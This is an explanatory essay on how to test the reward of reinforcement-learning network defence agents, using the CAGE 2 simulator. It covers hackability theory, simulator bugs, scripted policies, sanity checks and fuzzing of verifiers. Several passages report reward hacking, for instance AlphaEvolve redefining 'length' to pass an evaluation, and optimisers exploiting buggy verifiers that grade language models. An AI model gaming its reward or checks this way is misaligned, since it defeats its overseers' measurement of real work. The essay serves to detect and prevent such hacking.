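# Testing the reward of a protection agent by searching for unintended high-scoring policies

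## Protection agents and the gap between reward and intent

A protection agent is a system that learns, by reinforcement learning, to keep a valuable asset safe, usually against an opponent. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each of the agent's actions with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of it. The asset is most often a computer network, where the agent does some of the work of human defenders, such as spotting an intruder or cleaning an infected machine, at the speed of the attack. Researchers call this autonomous cyber defence. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field and found no system in operational use at the time. Most of the evidence about such agents comes from simulators.

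The owners of a network have an intended objective: what they want protected and what they would give up to protect it, whether or not anyone has written this down. The agent trains on a proxy reward that stands in for that objective. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) can therefore score well while leaving a server open or locking staff out of their machines. Such a policy is an unintended high-reward policy, and testing a reward means searching for these policies before deployment.

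### The CAGE 2 network

CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2, or CAGE 2, is a public competition in which entrants train an agent to defend a factory network simulated in CybORG. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group opened it to entrants on 1 April 2022. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) calls it the most popular benchmark of its kind and counts more than 35 methods for it. It is a good example for learning to test a reward because it is small and other researchers have published analyses of its faults. Agents can be trained in the same way to protect other assets. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a sister challenge in which several agents protect a network of drones, and lists a power-network contest among the public competitions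 in reinforcement learning.

The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory depends on. In simulators like this, a red agent attacks the network, a blue agent defends it, and green agents represent ordinary users.

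The red agent starts every episode with a foothold on one user machine, and the blue agent can never evict it from there. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this restriction is meant to rule out trivial defences. From the foothold, the attacker has to find the machines on a subnet, list the services on one of them, exploit a weakness, escalate to root access (full administrator control) and move on, until it reaches the operational server and disrupts it. Two scripts carry out the attacks. B-line is given the layout in advance and takes the shortest route it can to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and works through each subnet machine by machine. A third script, Sleep, does nothing and serves as a check on false alarms.

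The state of this environment consists of the services on every machine, what the attacker has learned about them, and the access it holds at a given moment. Le and Stadler, who wrote out the whole scenario as a formal model, put the number of possible states on the order of 10³⁹. The blue agent takes one action, a single command, per time step. It can sleep, monitor the whole network, or aim one of eleven commands at one of the 13 machines. The eleven are Analyse (inspect the machine), Remove (remove an intruder who lacks root), Restore (return the machine to its original configuration, which works even against root), and eight that each set up a different kind of decoy service to trap an attacker. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) gives the total as 2 + 13 × 11 = 145 actions.

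A policy gives a probability to each action, depending on what the agent has observed. Its return is the total reward over an episode of, say, 100 steps. Training usually maximises a discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is at most 1 and later rewards weigh less if it is below 1. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, trained with γ = 0.99 but scored agents on undiscounted totals, as the competition does. Seen from the first step, a penalty at step 100 therefore has about 37% of the weight in training that it has in the final score.

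The blue agent sees only 52 bits, four per machine, which encode signs of scanning or exploitation and some indication of the attacker's access. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired version of the simulator with a guide to its inner workings, gives the chance of noticing most exploits as 95%. Because the agent can't see the true state, the setting is partially observable. The best it can do is keep a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and update it after each action and observation. But the simulator computes the reward from the true state, so the agent can lose points over an intruder it had no way to see.

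### What the standard reward adds and subtracts

It adds nothing. Every term is a penalty. Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10i

where h is the number of hosts on which the attacker has root, s is the number of servers on which it has root, b is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. User machines and operational hosts count towards h; the enterprise servers and the operational server count towards s. The 1 inside the bracket cancels the permanent foothold. The best possible return is therefore zero, for an episode in which the attacker gains no further root access and the defender never restores anything.

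In the reward formula, one Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of root access on a user machine, and one step of disruption carries the same penalty as ten Restores. These ratios are design choices, and the owners of a real factory might well choose others. Analyse, Remove and decoys carry no penalty. Restore is penalised because it interrupts somebody's work, but the formula has no other term for users. A later competition in the series, *cage challenge 4*, adds one by deducting points from the defenders whenever a green agent cannot work, for instance because a machine is down for restoration.

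Published accounts differ on which compromises reduce the reward. Kiely and colleagues subtract for root access only, so an intruder with ordinary user rights incurs no penalty, however long it stays and whatever it reads. Le and Stadler's model penalizes any compromised machine. Anyone testing this reward would have to check the code to see which rule applies.

The same total can also describe outcomes that a factory manager would regard as different. The winning entry averaged −13.76 over 100 steps against B-line. A return of about −14 could come from fourteen Restores and no other loss, or from one step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server, plus four points of other losses.

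### Why protection is hard to reward

A defender succeeds when nothing happens, which makes its success hard to score. Against the Sleep script, the agents of Bates and colleagues always got zero, but so would an agent that ignored the network. Penalties are rare and often come well after the mistake that let the attacker in. Designers therefore feel pressure to add extra reward terms, but Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that dense, heavily engineered rewards may bias agents towards riskier solutions.

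A blue agent's return is an average over whatever the red agent happens to do, so it reflects the attacker's behaviour as well as the defender's. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the red agent B-line never touches the three operational hosts, because it always reaches the operational server first. A blue agent trained against B-line alone can therefore neglect those hosts without losing reward, but a human attacker who noticed would target them. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which collects the experience of 25 specialists at a workshop, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) expect policies trained only against fixed scripts to transfer poorly to real networks.

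Defence can also disrupt legitimate use. The surest way to keep intruders off a machine is to keep everyone off it, and a reward that counts only compromises does not penalise this. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic. The owners should decide how much disruption a given amount of safety justifies, but most have never had to put a number on it.

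Finally, nobody can compute the CAGE 2 reward on a real network, because nobody has a reliable list of the machines that the attacker controls. The reward can be computed only in the simulator, and it is only as accurate as the simulator's model of attacks and defences. However, because the tester can see the simulator's full state, they can also compute an independent measure of real protection and its side effects that is not used in training. Hicks and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators look beyond average reward and record how often attackers hit hosts, which hosts they hit, and where in the network the defender acts.

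### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the general worry into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward (the intended objective, supposing somebody had managed to write it down as numbers). The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

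J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable if no change of policy does this.

Their toy example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though two clean rooms are worth more than one.

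In CAGE 2, the reward can favor leaving an attacker in place even when the owners would prefer to remove it. Suppose the attacker gains root on a user machine with nine steps left in the episode and gets no further. Leaving it there loses 0.9 points, or 0.1 per step. Restoring the machine loses 1 point, plus 0.1 if the attacker's access counts for a step before it is removed, so leaving the attacker scores higher. But if the owners would have set the penalty for root access on that machine at 0.2 per step, leaving the attacker would lose 1.8 points and restoring the machine at most 1.2, which makes the higher-scoring policy worse by their standard.

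Choosing the reward's values more carefully may not fix this, given the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues. They state in their abstract that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same. The exact theorem also allows two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that meets this condition has no errors that matter, so the exception offers little help to someone whose proxy is a rough guess.

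The reason lies in how returns add up. For a given policy, let F(s,a) be its visit count: the expected number of times, discounted if need be, that it takes action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

with the sum over all states and actions. The rewards are prices, the visit counts are quantities, and the return is the bill. Nothing else about the policy enters into it. Imagine a defender that tosses a coin at the start of each episode, then plays policy A on heads and policy B on tails. Its visit counts are the average of A's and B's. Because the bill is linear in the quantities, its return is also the average of theirs, under the proxy and under the true reward alike.

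We can plot each policy as a point, with proxy return on the horizontal axis and true return on the vertical axis. Choosing between two policies with a biased coin gives a point on the straight line between them, and varying the bias fills in that line, so the points form a convex shape. If the shape is two-dimensional, it contains two points where one has more proxy return but less true return than the other. Only a line can avoid this, and it must be horizontal, so that every policy has the same true return, vertical, so that every policy has the same proxy return, or upward-sloping, so that both rewards rank all policies the same way.

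That is a simplified version of the argument for policies with memory, which can remember how the coin fell. Tossing a coin doesn't work for policies that look only at the present state. Somebody who tosses once and then walks steadily left or right along a corridor behaves quite differently from somebody who tosses at every step. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that the visit counts of any open set of policies (roughly, any set with some volume) fill a region with volume. The same result then follows because expected reward is linear in the visit counts.

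Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help because both sets still have volume. But for any reward and any finite list of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is another reward that is unhackable with respect to the first and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This shows only that such a proxy exists, which is no reason to think that the proxy being considered is one.

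The theorem covers only finite problems with full observation and rewards that depend on the current state and action. The coin-toss step doesn't depend on what the defender can see, so partial observability seems unlikely to make a proxy unhackable, though Skalse and colleagues leave more general settings to later work. A bigger limitation is that the definition of hackability doesn't account for how large a discrepancy is or how likely training is to find it. A discrepancy of a thousandth of a point makes a pair of rewards hackable. So does a policy that performs very well but has a poor proxy score, even if no training run would find it and it harms nobody. The paper states that a hackable reward need not get hacked in practice.

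A protection agent's reward is almost certainly hackable, so the more useful question is whether training could reach a policy that increases proxy return while causing harm the owners would object to. A search can show that such a policy exists by finding one, but it can't prove that none exists. A failed search shows only that these methods, with this much effort, found nothing serious.

### Three kinds of fault, three repairs

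When a search finds bad behaviour, the tester has to work out where the fault is, because the wrong repair won't fix it.

A reward flaw makes bad behaviour score well even in a perfect simulator. In CAGE 2, the Restore action carries a penalty of 1 on any machine, so resetting a clerk's computer is penalised as much as resetting the server that keeps the factory running. Hicks and colleagues use this pair to show how a reward can equate things that an operator never would. An agent that occasionally takes the operational server down as a precaution receives no larger a penalty than if it had picked a spare desktop. More realistic machines and cleverer attackers would not change that, so the designer has to change the penalty or measure the interruption directly.

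A simulator flaw lets a policy earn reward in ways that would not work in reality. In the version of CAGE 2 that the contestants used, an exploit that should have worked failed on two of the user machines, and the agent's first observation wrongly reported scans on every machine. Both bugs were fixed in August 2022, after the deadline. Bates and colleagues then retrained the winning design on the repaired version, and its average return over 100 steps against B-line fell from −13.76 to −15.99. On the old version, they reproduced the original score. Against Meander, the return on the repaired version barely changed, from −16.6 to −17.0. About two points of the winning score against B-line therefore depended on the bugs, which no change to the reward formula would have exposed. Because the two fixes were released together, the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from each.

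A flaw in the simulator can look like a flaw in the reward. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. The written reward formula was fine, but the simulator did not always subtract the points as it should have. Raising the penalty would have increased the deduction for exploits that already triggered it, without correcting the simulator's failure to penalize the others.

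A policy weakness is a situation that the trained agent handles badly although the reward correctly marks the result as bad. Bates and colleagues describe one in the background to the winning design. With a plain version of its learning algorithm, the agent struggled to match decoys to machines. It could place the same decoy twice, or pick a less effective one than was available. A useless decoy loses no points in itself, but it uses up a step, and if the attacker then gains root, the agent receives the penalty it should. The reward therefore already favored better decoy choices, but the agent had not learned to make them. The fix was to change the agent's actions rather than the reward, by giving it a single decoy action with a fixed rule that chooses the most effective decoy for the machine. Some apparent weaknesses may not even be mistakes. An agent looks wasteful if it uses Restore, which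 carries a penalty, where Remove would have worked without one. But Remove works only if the intruder lacks root, and the blue agent often can't tell whether the intruder has it. The original simulator also reported every Remove as a success, whether it had worked or not. The agent therefore has some reason to accept the penalty for Restore, which always works.

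## Checks to make before any training

A tester can find some of these faults before anyone trains an agent. The tester first needs a second score, separate from the reward, because an agent can get a high return either by protecting the network well or by exploiting a fault in the reward.

### Building an independent measure

The second score independently measures protection and its side effects. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to begin by writing down the assets to protect, the services that must stay available and the attacker's assumed abilities. The tester can turn each item into a count, such as the number of steps in which the attacker controls a server, or the number in which staff can't reach their files. The counts should come from the simulator's state, not the reward code, because a bug in that code would otherwise distort both scores.

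The tester also has to decide when to count. In CAGE 2 and similar simulators, the attacker moves first in each time step, the defender moves second, and the simulator then computes the reward. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates and colleagues point out that this order hides some intrusions. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward for the state of the network is the same as if the attack had failed. They propose a ground-truth score, which for time step t is

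Score(t) = max(m_during, m_end)

where m_during is the number of compromised machines partway through the step and m_end is the number at its end. If the attacker holds three machines partway through and the defender then frees one, the score is 3 rather than 2. Lower scores are better.

In one extreme case, their experiments used Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator than CAGE 2, with the machines in a line and an attacker that struck on 90% of steps and never failed. One group of agents earned 1 point for every step that ended with no machine compromised. When the attacker moved first, these agents learned to restore a machine on all 100 steps of the episode and earned the maximum 100 points. Their ground-truth score was 0.90, because the attacker had taken a machine in about nine steps out of ten. No defender could have done better with that order of moves. But a return of 100 does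 not show that the attacker ever got in, and on a real network an intruder might have copied files each time.

The ground-truth score also doesn't count restorations. These agents have the best possible score even though they reset a computer at every step, which makes it useless to the person who works on it. The tester needs to measure disruption to users separately.

### Five rewards compared on the same measure

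Because the ground-truth score doesn't depend on the training reward, Bates and colleagues could use it to compare agents trained on different rewards. The dense rewards gave a penalty for each compromised machine at every step, while the sparse ones gave points only in one or two kinds of situation. They did 25 separate training runs for each reward on each version of the network, and evaluated every final policy over 1,000 episodes. They tested all five rewards in Yawning Titan and four of them in MiniCAGE, Emerson and colleagues' fast rewrite of CAGE 2. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step.

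| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan | Score in Yawning Titan | Score in MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
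| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |

In MiniCAGE, the complex dense reward is the standard CAGE 2 reward. The sparse positive reward there also requires the attacker to be confined to the user subnet. The two rewards with a negative part include a penalty that applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server.

The Yawning Titan scores are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines and three orders of play (attacker first, defender first, and random). The best sparse reward scored much lower than the complex dense one, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.38 to 2.63 and 5.10 to 7.32 respectively. On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, every run with either of the two best sparse rewards reached the optimum of 0.90, whereas no run with a dense reward did. The two best sparse rewards also had the lowest average scores with a second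 learning algorithm.

The order of play mattered almost as much as the reward. When the attacker always moved first, the sparse positive-negative agents averaged 0.90 compromised machines. When the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond, they averaged 4.50 and the complex dense agents averaged 13.24. The paper recommends a random order as the default for evaluation because real attackers don't take turns.

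The sparse negative reward did poorly because an agent that receives a signal only when it has lost the whole network gets less to learn from as it improves. To check whether the sparse positive reward did better because its values were positive, the researchers subtracted 1 from each value on a 10-machine network, so that a safe step earned 0 and any other step −1. The agents did about as well as before when the order of play was fixed and slightly worse when it was random, so the sign of the reward is not the main reason for the difference.

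In MiniCAGE the differences are much smaller. The intervals overlap slightly, at 1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse positive reward and 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard reward. The gap estimated from those intervals is roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a difference. The sparse positive-negative reward, at 1.35, can't be distinguished from the standard reward.

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards give more effective agents with lower-risk policies. They cite MiniCAGE results in which the attacker gained privileged access to the operational server 0.33 times per episode and to enterprise servers 1.31 times against the sparse positive agents, compared with 8.12 and 21.80 times against agents trained on the standard reward. The sparse positive agents kept more than nine-tenths of the attacker's privileged access on user machines, where it does the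 least harm.

But the attacker disrupted the operational server, which the factory depends on, 0.28 times per episode against the sparse positive agents and only 0.03 times against the standard ones. The ground-truth score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every machine equally, so an agent that protects clerks' computers well can get a better score even if the attacker occasionally disrupts the server. The standard agents also had a lower risk in MiniCAGE. In the worst 5% of cases, they averaged 2.02 compromised machines per step, compared with 3.11 for the sparse positive agents. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive and sparse positive-negative rewards had a lower risk than the dense ones, but the sparse negative reward had the highest risk of all.

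When the researchers rescored the agents with the CAGE 2 reward, the results were again mixed. The sparse positive agents had a better median than the standard agents, −0.97 against −1.09 per step, but a worse mean, −1.37 against −0.99, because they were usually better but occasionally much worse. The paper suggests that more tuning might remove the bad episodes. It also considers that the best way to save the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker busy there. The paper calls this strategy untenable in practice, though an owner who cares mostly about the factory might disagree.

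The sparse positive-negative reward subtracts a point for every disruption, but agents trained with it suffered 2.56 disruptions per episode, about nine times as many as agents whose reward had no such penalty. This looks more like a weakness in the policy than a flaw in the reward, since the reward does penalize disruptions.

The standard agents in this comparison also did badly by their own reward. Their mean of −0.99 per step is about −99 for an episode, whereas the winning CAGE 2 design, retrained on the repaired simulator, averaged −15.99 against the same attacker. The standard agents restored a machine on about 86 of every 100 steps, at a penalty of 1 point each time. The researchers did not tune the default training settings, so the results are good evidence that the standard reward is hard to learn from with those settings, but much weaker evidence that its highest-scoring policies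 protect the network badly.

The claim that sparse rewards lead agents to use costly actions sparingly also calls for caution. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored machines 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for the standard agents, and mostly restored user machines. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, however, they restored at every step, compared with 81 times for the complex dense agents. The paper says that sparse rewards work well here partly because each episode starts with the network in or near the desired state, and it doesn't claim that they are better everywhere.

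A tester who relied on the ground-truth score alone would have missed the disruptions. It is safer to record compromises by type of machine, disruptions of critical services, and time lost by users as separate numbers, and to report the worst episodes as well as the average. Adding them into one total would require choosing weights, which is the problem the independent measure is meant to help with.

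### Exchange rates and scripted policies

A reward that adds up penalties sets how much of one harm counts the same as a given amount of another. The tester can calculate these trade-offs by hand, and the owners can judge them without knowing reinforcement learning.

Bates and colleagues list several penalties in the CAGE 2 reward that they consider mistaken. Root access on an operational host carries a penalty of 0.1 per step, the same as on a user machine, although an attacker on an operational host needs fewer steps to reach the operational server. Root access on the operational server carries the same penalty as on an enterprise server, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to disrupting the factory. The first of these faults matters only against an attacker that goes through the operational hosts, which B-line never does.

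A tester can judge the exchange rates between reward terms more easily by computing the returns of scripted policies, which are fixed rules such as "restore at every step". Each return takes a few minutes to compute. Hicks and colleagues give sample values for a typical reward: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring it and +0.1 for making no intervention. An invented example applies these values to a network with one machine, which an intruder controls from the first of 100 steps. Restoring the machine cleans it for that step, but the intruder returns on the next one. Investigating takes ten steps, during which the machine stays compromised, and then the defender closes the intruder's way in with no further penalty. The defender can also lock the intruder out permanently by cutting the machine off from the network, which carries the same penalty as a restore.

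| Scripted policy | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 × (−2 + 0.1) | −190 |
| Restore at every step | 100 × (−1) | −100 |
| Investigate for ten steps, then do nothing | 10 × (−2) + 90 × 0.1 | −11 |
| Cut the machine off once, then do nothing | −1 + 99 × 0.1 | +8.9 |

Disconnecting the machine has by far the highest return, but it leaves someone without a computer for the whole episode. Most owners would surely prefer the investigation. Disconnecting scores higher because the reward has no term for the effect on users. The reward would have to deduct about 0.2 for each step the machine is offline before the investigation scored higher.

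Episode length also affects the ranking. In episodes of 19 steps or fewer, restoring at every step scores higher than investigating, because too few quiet steps follow the ten bad ones to make up for them. The tester should therefore score the scripts with the same episode length and discounting as the training run.

Rewards in actual use have similar terms. According to Bates and colleagues, the reward that comes with Yawning Titan subtracts 10 for isolating a machine and adds 0.5 for each step on which the defender does nothing, so twenty such steps offset one isolation. On those two terms alone, isolating a machine at the start and then doing nothing for 99 steps earns 39.5 points. The full reward has more terms, some of which might change the result, so the tester should run the script through the real code as well as calculating its score by hand.

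Some scripts already exist for CAGE 2. To check that MiniCAGE behaves like the original simulator, Emerson and colleagues ran three scripted defenders against two scripted attackers, with 500 episodes for each of the six pairings. One defender does nothing, and the other two, react-restore and react-decoy, are named for their responses. The rewards in the two simulators matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces the original's reward totals for these pairings, but both simulators could still be computing the wrong reward. A tester could check for this by recording the independent measure during the same runs and looking for a script that scores well on one and badly on the other. These runs would be quick in MiniCAGE, which is hundreds of times faster than the original when it simulates many episodes in parallel.

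*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the clearest published case of a script exposing a flaw. The paper compares systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Reinforcement learning might have found strange solutions even though ordinary ones were available, so the researchers wrote two scripts, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward on the walking and crawling tasks. Because the scripts involved no learning, the fault had to lie in the reward or the simulator. The researchers wrote them to explain behaviour they had already seen, so the case is better evidence that a script can confirm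 a flaw than that it would have found the flaw first.

A script can test only behaviour that somebody has thought of. It makes sense to include the policy that does the least, the one that disrupts the most, and the standard procedure of the organisation's human defenders. If the standard procedure doesn't score highest, the tester needs to know why.

### Sanity checks on the design

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) introduces eight checks for finding faults in a reward, most of which need no training. Knox and colleagues tried the checks on rewards from 19 published papers about self-driving cars and studied ten of the papers closely, often writing to the researchers behind them for missing details. They suspect that the faults they found are also common in other uses of reinforcement learning, and the checks apply to protection agents too.

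One check is to compare the reward's ranking of two outcomes with a ranking that nobody would dispute. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. The designers had rewarded progress along the road so heavily that driving halfway outweighed the collision. A tester of a network defender could compare an episode in which the critical server goes down with one in which it stays up but several desktops have to be restored.

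A more demanding check asks how much risk the reward tolerates. Take a bad outcome A, a safe outcome B and a good outcome C, and write G for the return of each. There is a probability p of the good outcome at which the gamble and the safe choice have equal returns:

G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

For driving, A is the crash, B is staying parked and C is a completed trip. Knox and colleagues converted p into the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked score the same. For all nine rewards, this distance was shorter than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even under the most cautious reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score higher than a parked car. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is so large that neither point matters much.

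The same calculation works for CAGE 2. Let A be one step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server (−10), B be restoring a machine now (−1), and C be leaving the intruder alone without any disruption following (0). If p is the chance of C rather than A when the intruder is left in place, the two choices score equally when −1 = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−10), which gives p = 0.9. Ignoring the smaller penalties for root access, leaving the intruder in place scores higher whenever the chance that it leads to one step of disruption is below 10%. A factory manager can probably say whether a one-in-ten chance of a stoppage is worth taking to avoid restoring one computer, even with no opinion on whether the penalty for disruption should be 10 points.

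Another check is whether the reward uses shaping, which gives extra points for behaviour the designer expects to help rather than for outcomes. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers used it. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping stated which terms were shaping and which measured success. In the sample reward for network defence, the +0.1 for not intervening is shaping because it rewards what the defender does rather than the state of the network.

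One known safe way to shape a reward is to choose a function of the state and add the change in that function, suitably discounted, to the reward at every step. These additions largely cancel over an episode, so they don't change which policies are best, but they can speed up learning. Bates and colleagues note that nobody has established whether a designer can construct such a function for network defence, where the agent doesn't see the full state.

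Further checks give warnings rather than proof of a fault. If an attribute is missing, such as time lost by users, it does not affect the reward. A redundant attribute counts one outcome twice. In CAGE 2, for example, when the attacker disrupts the operational server, the defender usually loses 10 points in that step for the disruption and 1 more for the root access that made it possible. The owners may or may not have wanted a total penalty of 11. The description of the reward may also be incomplete. The discount factor, the rule for ending an episode and the length of a time step can all change which policy scores best, but only one of the ten closely studied papers described its reward and all of these settings thoroughly.

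The last warning sign is trial-and-error design, in which designers train an agent, dislike what it does, adjust the reward and train again. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process had worked this way. The method removes the failures that designers notice, which may be why the reviewers found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. But it also fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. A designer who trains the final agent for longer may get behaviour that never appeared while they were adjusting the reward.

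These checks take judgement and time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward. It describes some of the eight checks as impractical to do by hand in a complex domain, especially checking whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour. The survey proposes generating critical driving situations automatically as a first step towards automating the checks.

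Researchers have partly automated the ranking check. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a person's preferences between sets of trajectories agree with those the reward implies. Before training with a new reward, CARD, a system described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, tests whether the reward ranks successful trajectories stored from earlier rounds above failed ones. For a protection agent, scripted policies could supply the first trajectories.

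Both methods depend on somebody labelling or ranking the trajectories correctly. According to the paper that introduced the metric, it can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes. People may also be unable to see what matters. In the robot study, raters judged from videos whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly on HumanoidBench (0.26) and on a set of caregiving tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that are hard to see in a video. In one caregiving case, a robot that scored well for scratching an itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. An intrusion on a network is even harder to see, so people who rank episodes of network defence should have the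 independent measure in front of them.

### Fuzzing the reward code

A sound reward formula doesn't help if the program computes something else. Besides the missing penalties for some exploits, Emerson and colleagues found that the CAGE 2 simulator treated one type of decoy as another and included a decoy that the defender could never remove.

Fuzzing is a standard way to look for such bugs. The tester generates many unusual inputs, runs the program on them and looks for wrong outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers, which are programs that check an agent's result and assign the reward. It tested three kinds, all of the type used to train language models rather than cyber defence agents: one checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, one checks a request to a software tool, and one runs tests on a piece of code.

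For each kind of answer, Ray wrote a verifier with deliberate but realistic bugs and a stricter one for comparison. The buggy mathematics verifier, for example, accepted an answer if the first number in the text was right. He then generated answers with known faults and counted how many wrong ones each verifier accepted. Averaged over ten runs, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. These percentages don't estimate how common such bugs are, because Ray added the bugs himself and designed the wrong answers to trigger them.

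He also tried existing open-source checkers. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text but wasn't stated in the required form. Whether that is a bug depends on what the task demands. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool, which checks the format of tool requests, also accepted no wrong cases, but only because it failed to parse any of the 80 it received. A report on a fuzzing test should therefore give the number of inputs the program parsed as well as the number it wrongly accepted.

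Very simple optimisers found the planted bugs quickly. Ray gave two of them a fixed pool of answer templates and let them favour whichever earned reward. On the mathematics tasks with the buggy verifier, one ended with an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of its answers were correct by the strict standard. Random queries to that verifier found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The pool already contained answers that exploited the bugs, and Ray trained no language model, so these figures show how easily an optimiser settles on an exploit that is available to it. They do not measure how often a real training run would discover one.

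Adding the missing checks one at a time showed which wrong acceptances each bug caused. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut wrong acceptances from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. For code, refusing to accept printed text as proof of a correct result cut wrong acceptances from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests brought them to zero.

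A tester could fuzz the reward of a network simulator in a similar way. The tester uses a particular exploit to place the simulated attacker on a machine, computes the expected penalty from the written formula and compares it with what the code subtracts. CAGE 2 has eight exploits and 13 machines, so there are at most 104 combinations, few enough to try them all. This would directly test for the bug in which only some exploits triggered the penalty. The comparison can find differences between the code and the formula, but not errors in the formula itself.

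### Criticism before a run, and what gets past it

Anyone with a list of past reward hacking examples can also compare a new reward with it. The best field evidence on this practice comes from mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well on an evaluation function supplied by the user, which serves as the reward. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

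A full experiment can take days, so the researchers added two quick steps before it. The user first runs the starting program and the evaluation function in a sandbox and inspects the resulting scores and pictures. A language model then checks the set-up for patterns that had led to reward hacking in earlier experiments. The AlphaEvolve team had written these patterns into the model's instructions.

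Bäuerle and colleagues report that this critique effectively identified common hacks before the search began, but that hacks still commonly emerged during the search. In one case, an evaluation function measured length, and the system satisfied it by defining a new type of list for which "length" had a different meaning. A mathematician reading that function beforehand would have had little reason to question the word. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users typically launched a short exploratory run, looked at what the system had exploited, closed that loophole and started again.

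The study doesn't report how many hacks the critique caught or missed, and it had no comparison group working without the critique. The researchers call the evidence that these tools work limited. AlphaEvolve can write arbitrary code, whereas a protection agent in CAGE 2 chooses from 145 fixed actions and can't redefine anything. A network defender therefore has fewer ways to surprise its designers, but its reward also depends on an attacker's behaviour and on thousands of lines of simulator code that the reward's reviewer may never have read.

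## Training strong optimisers against the reward

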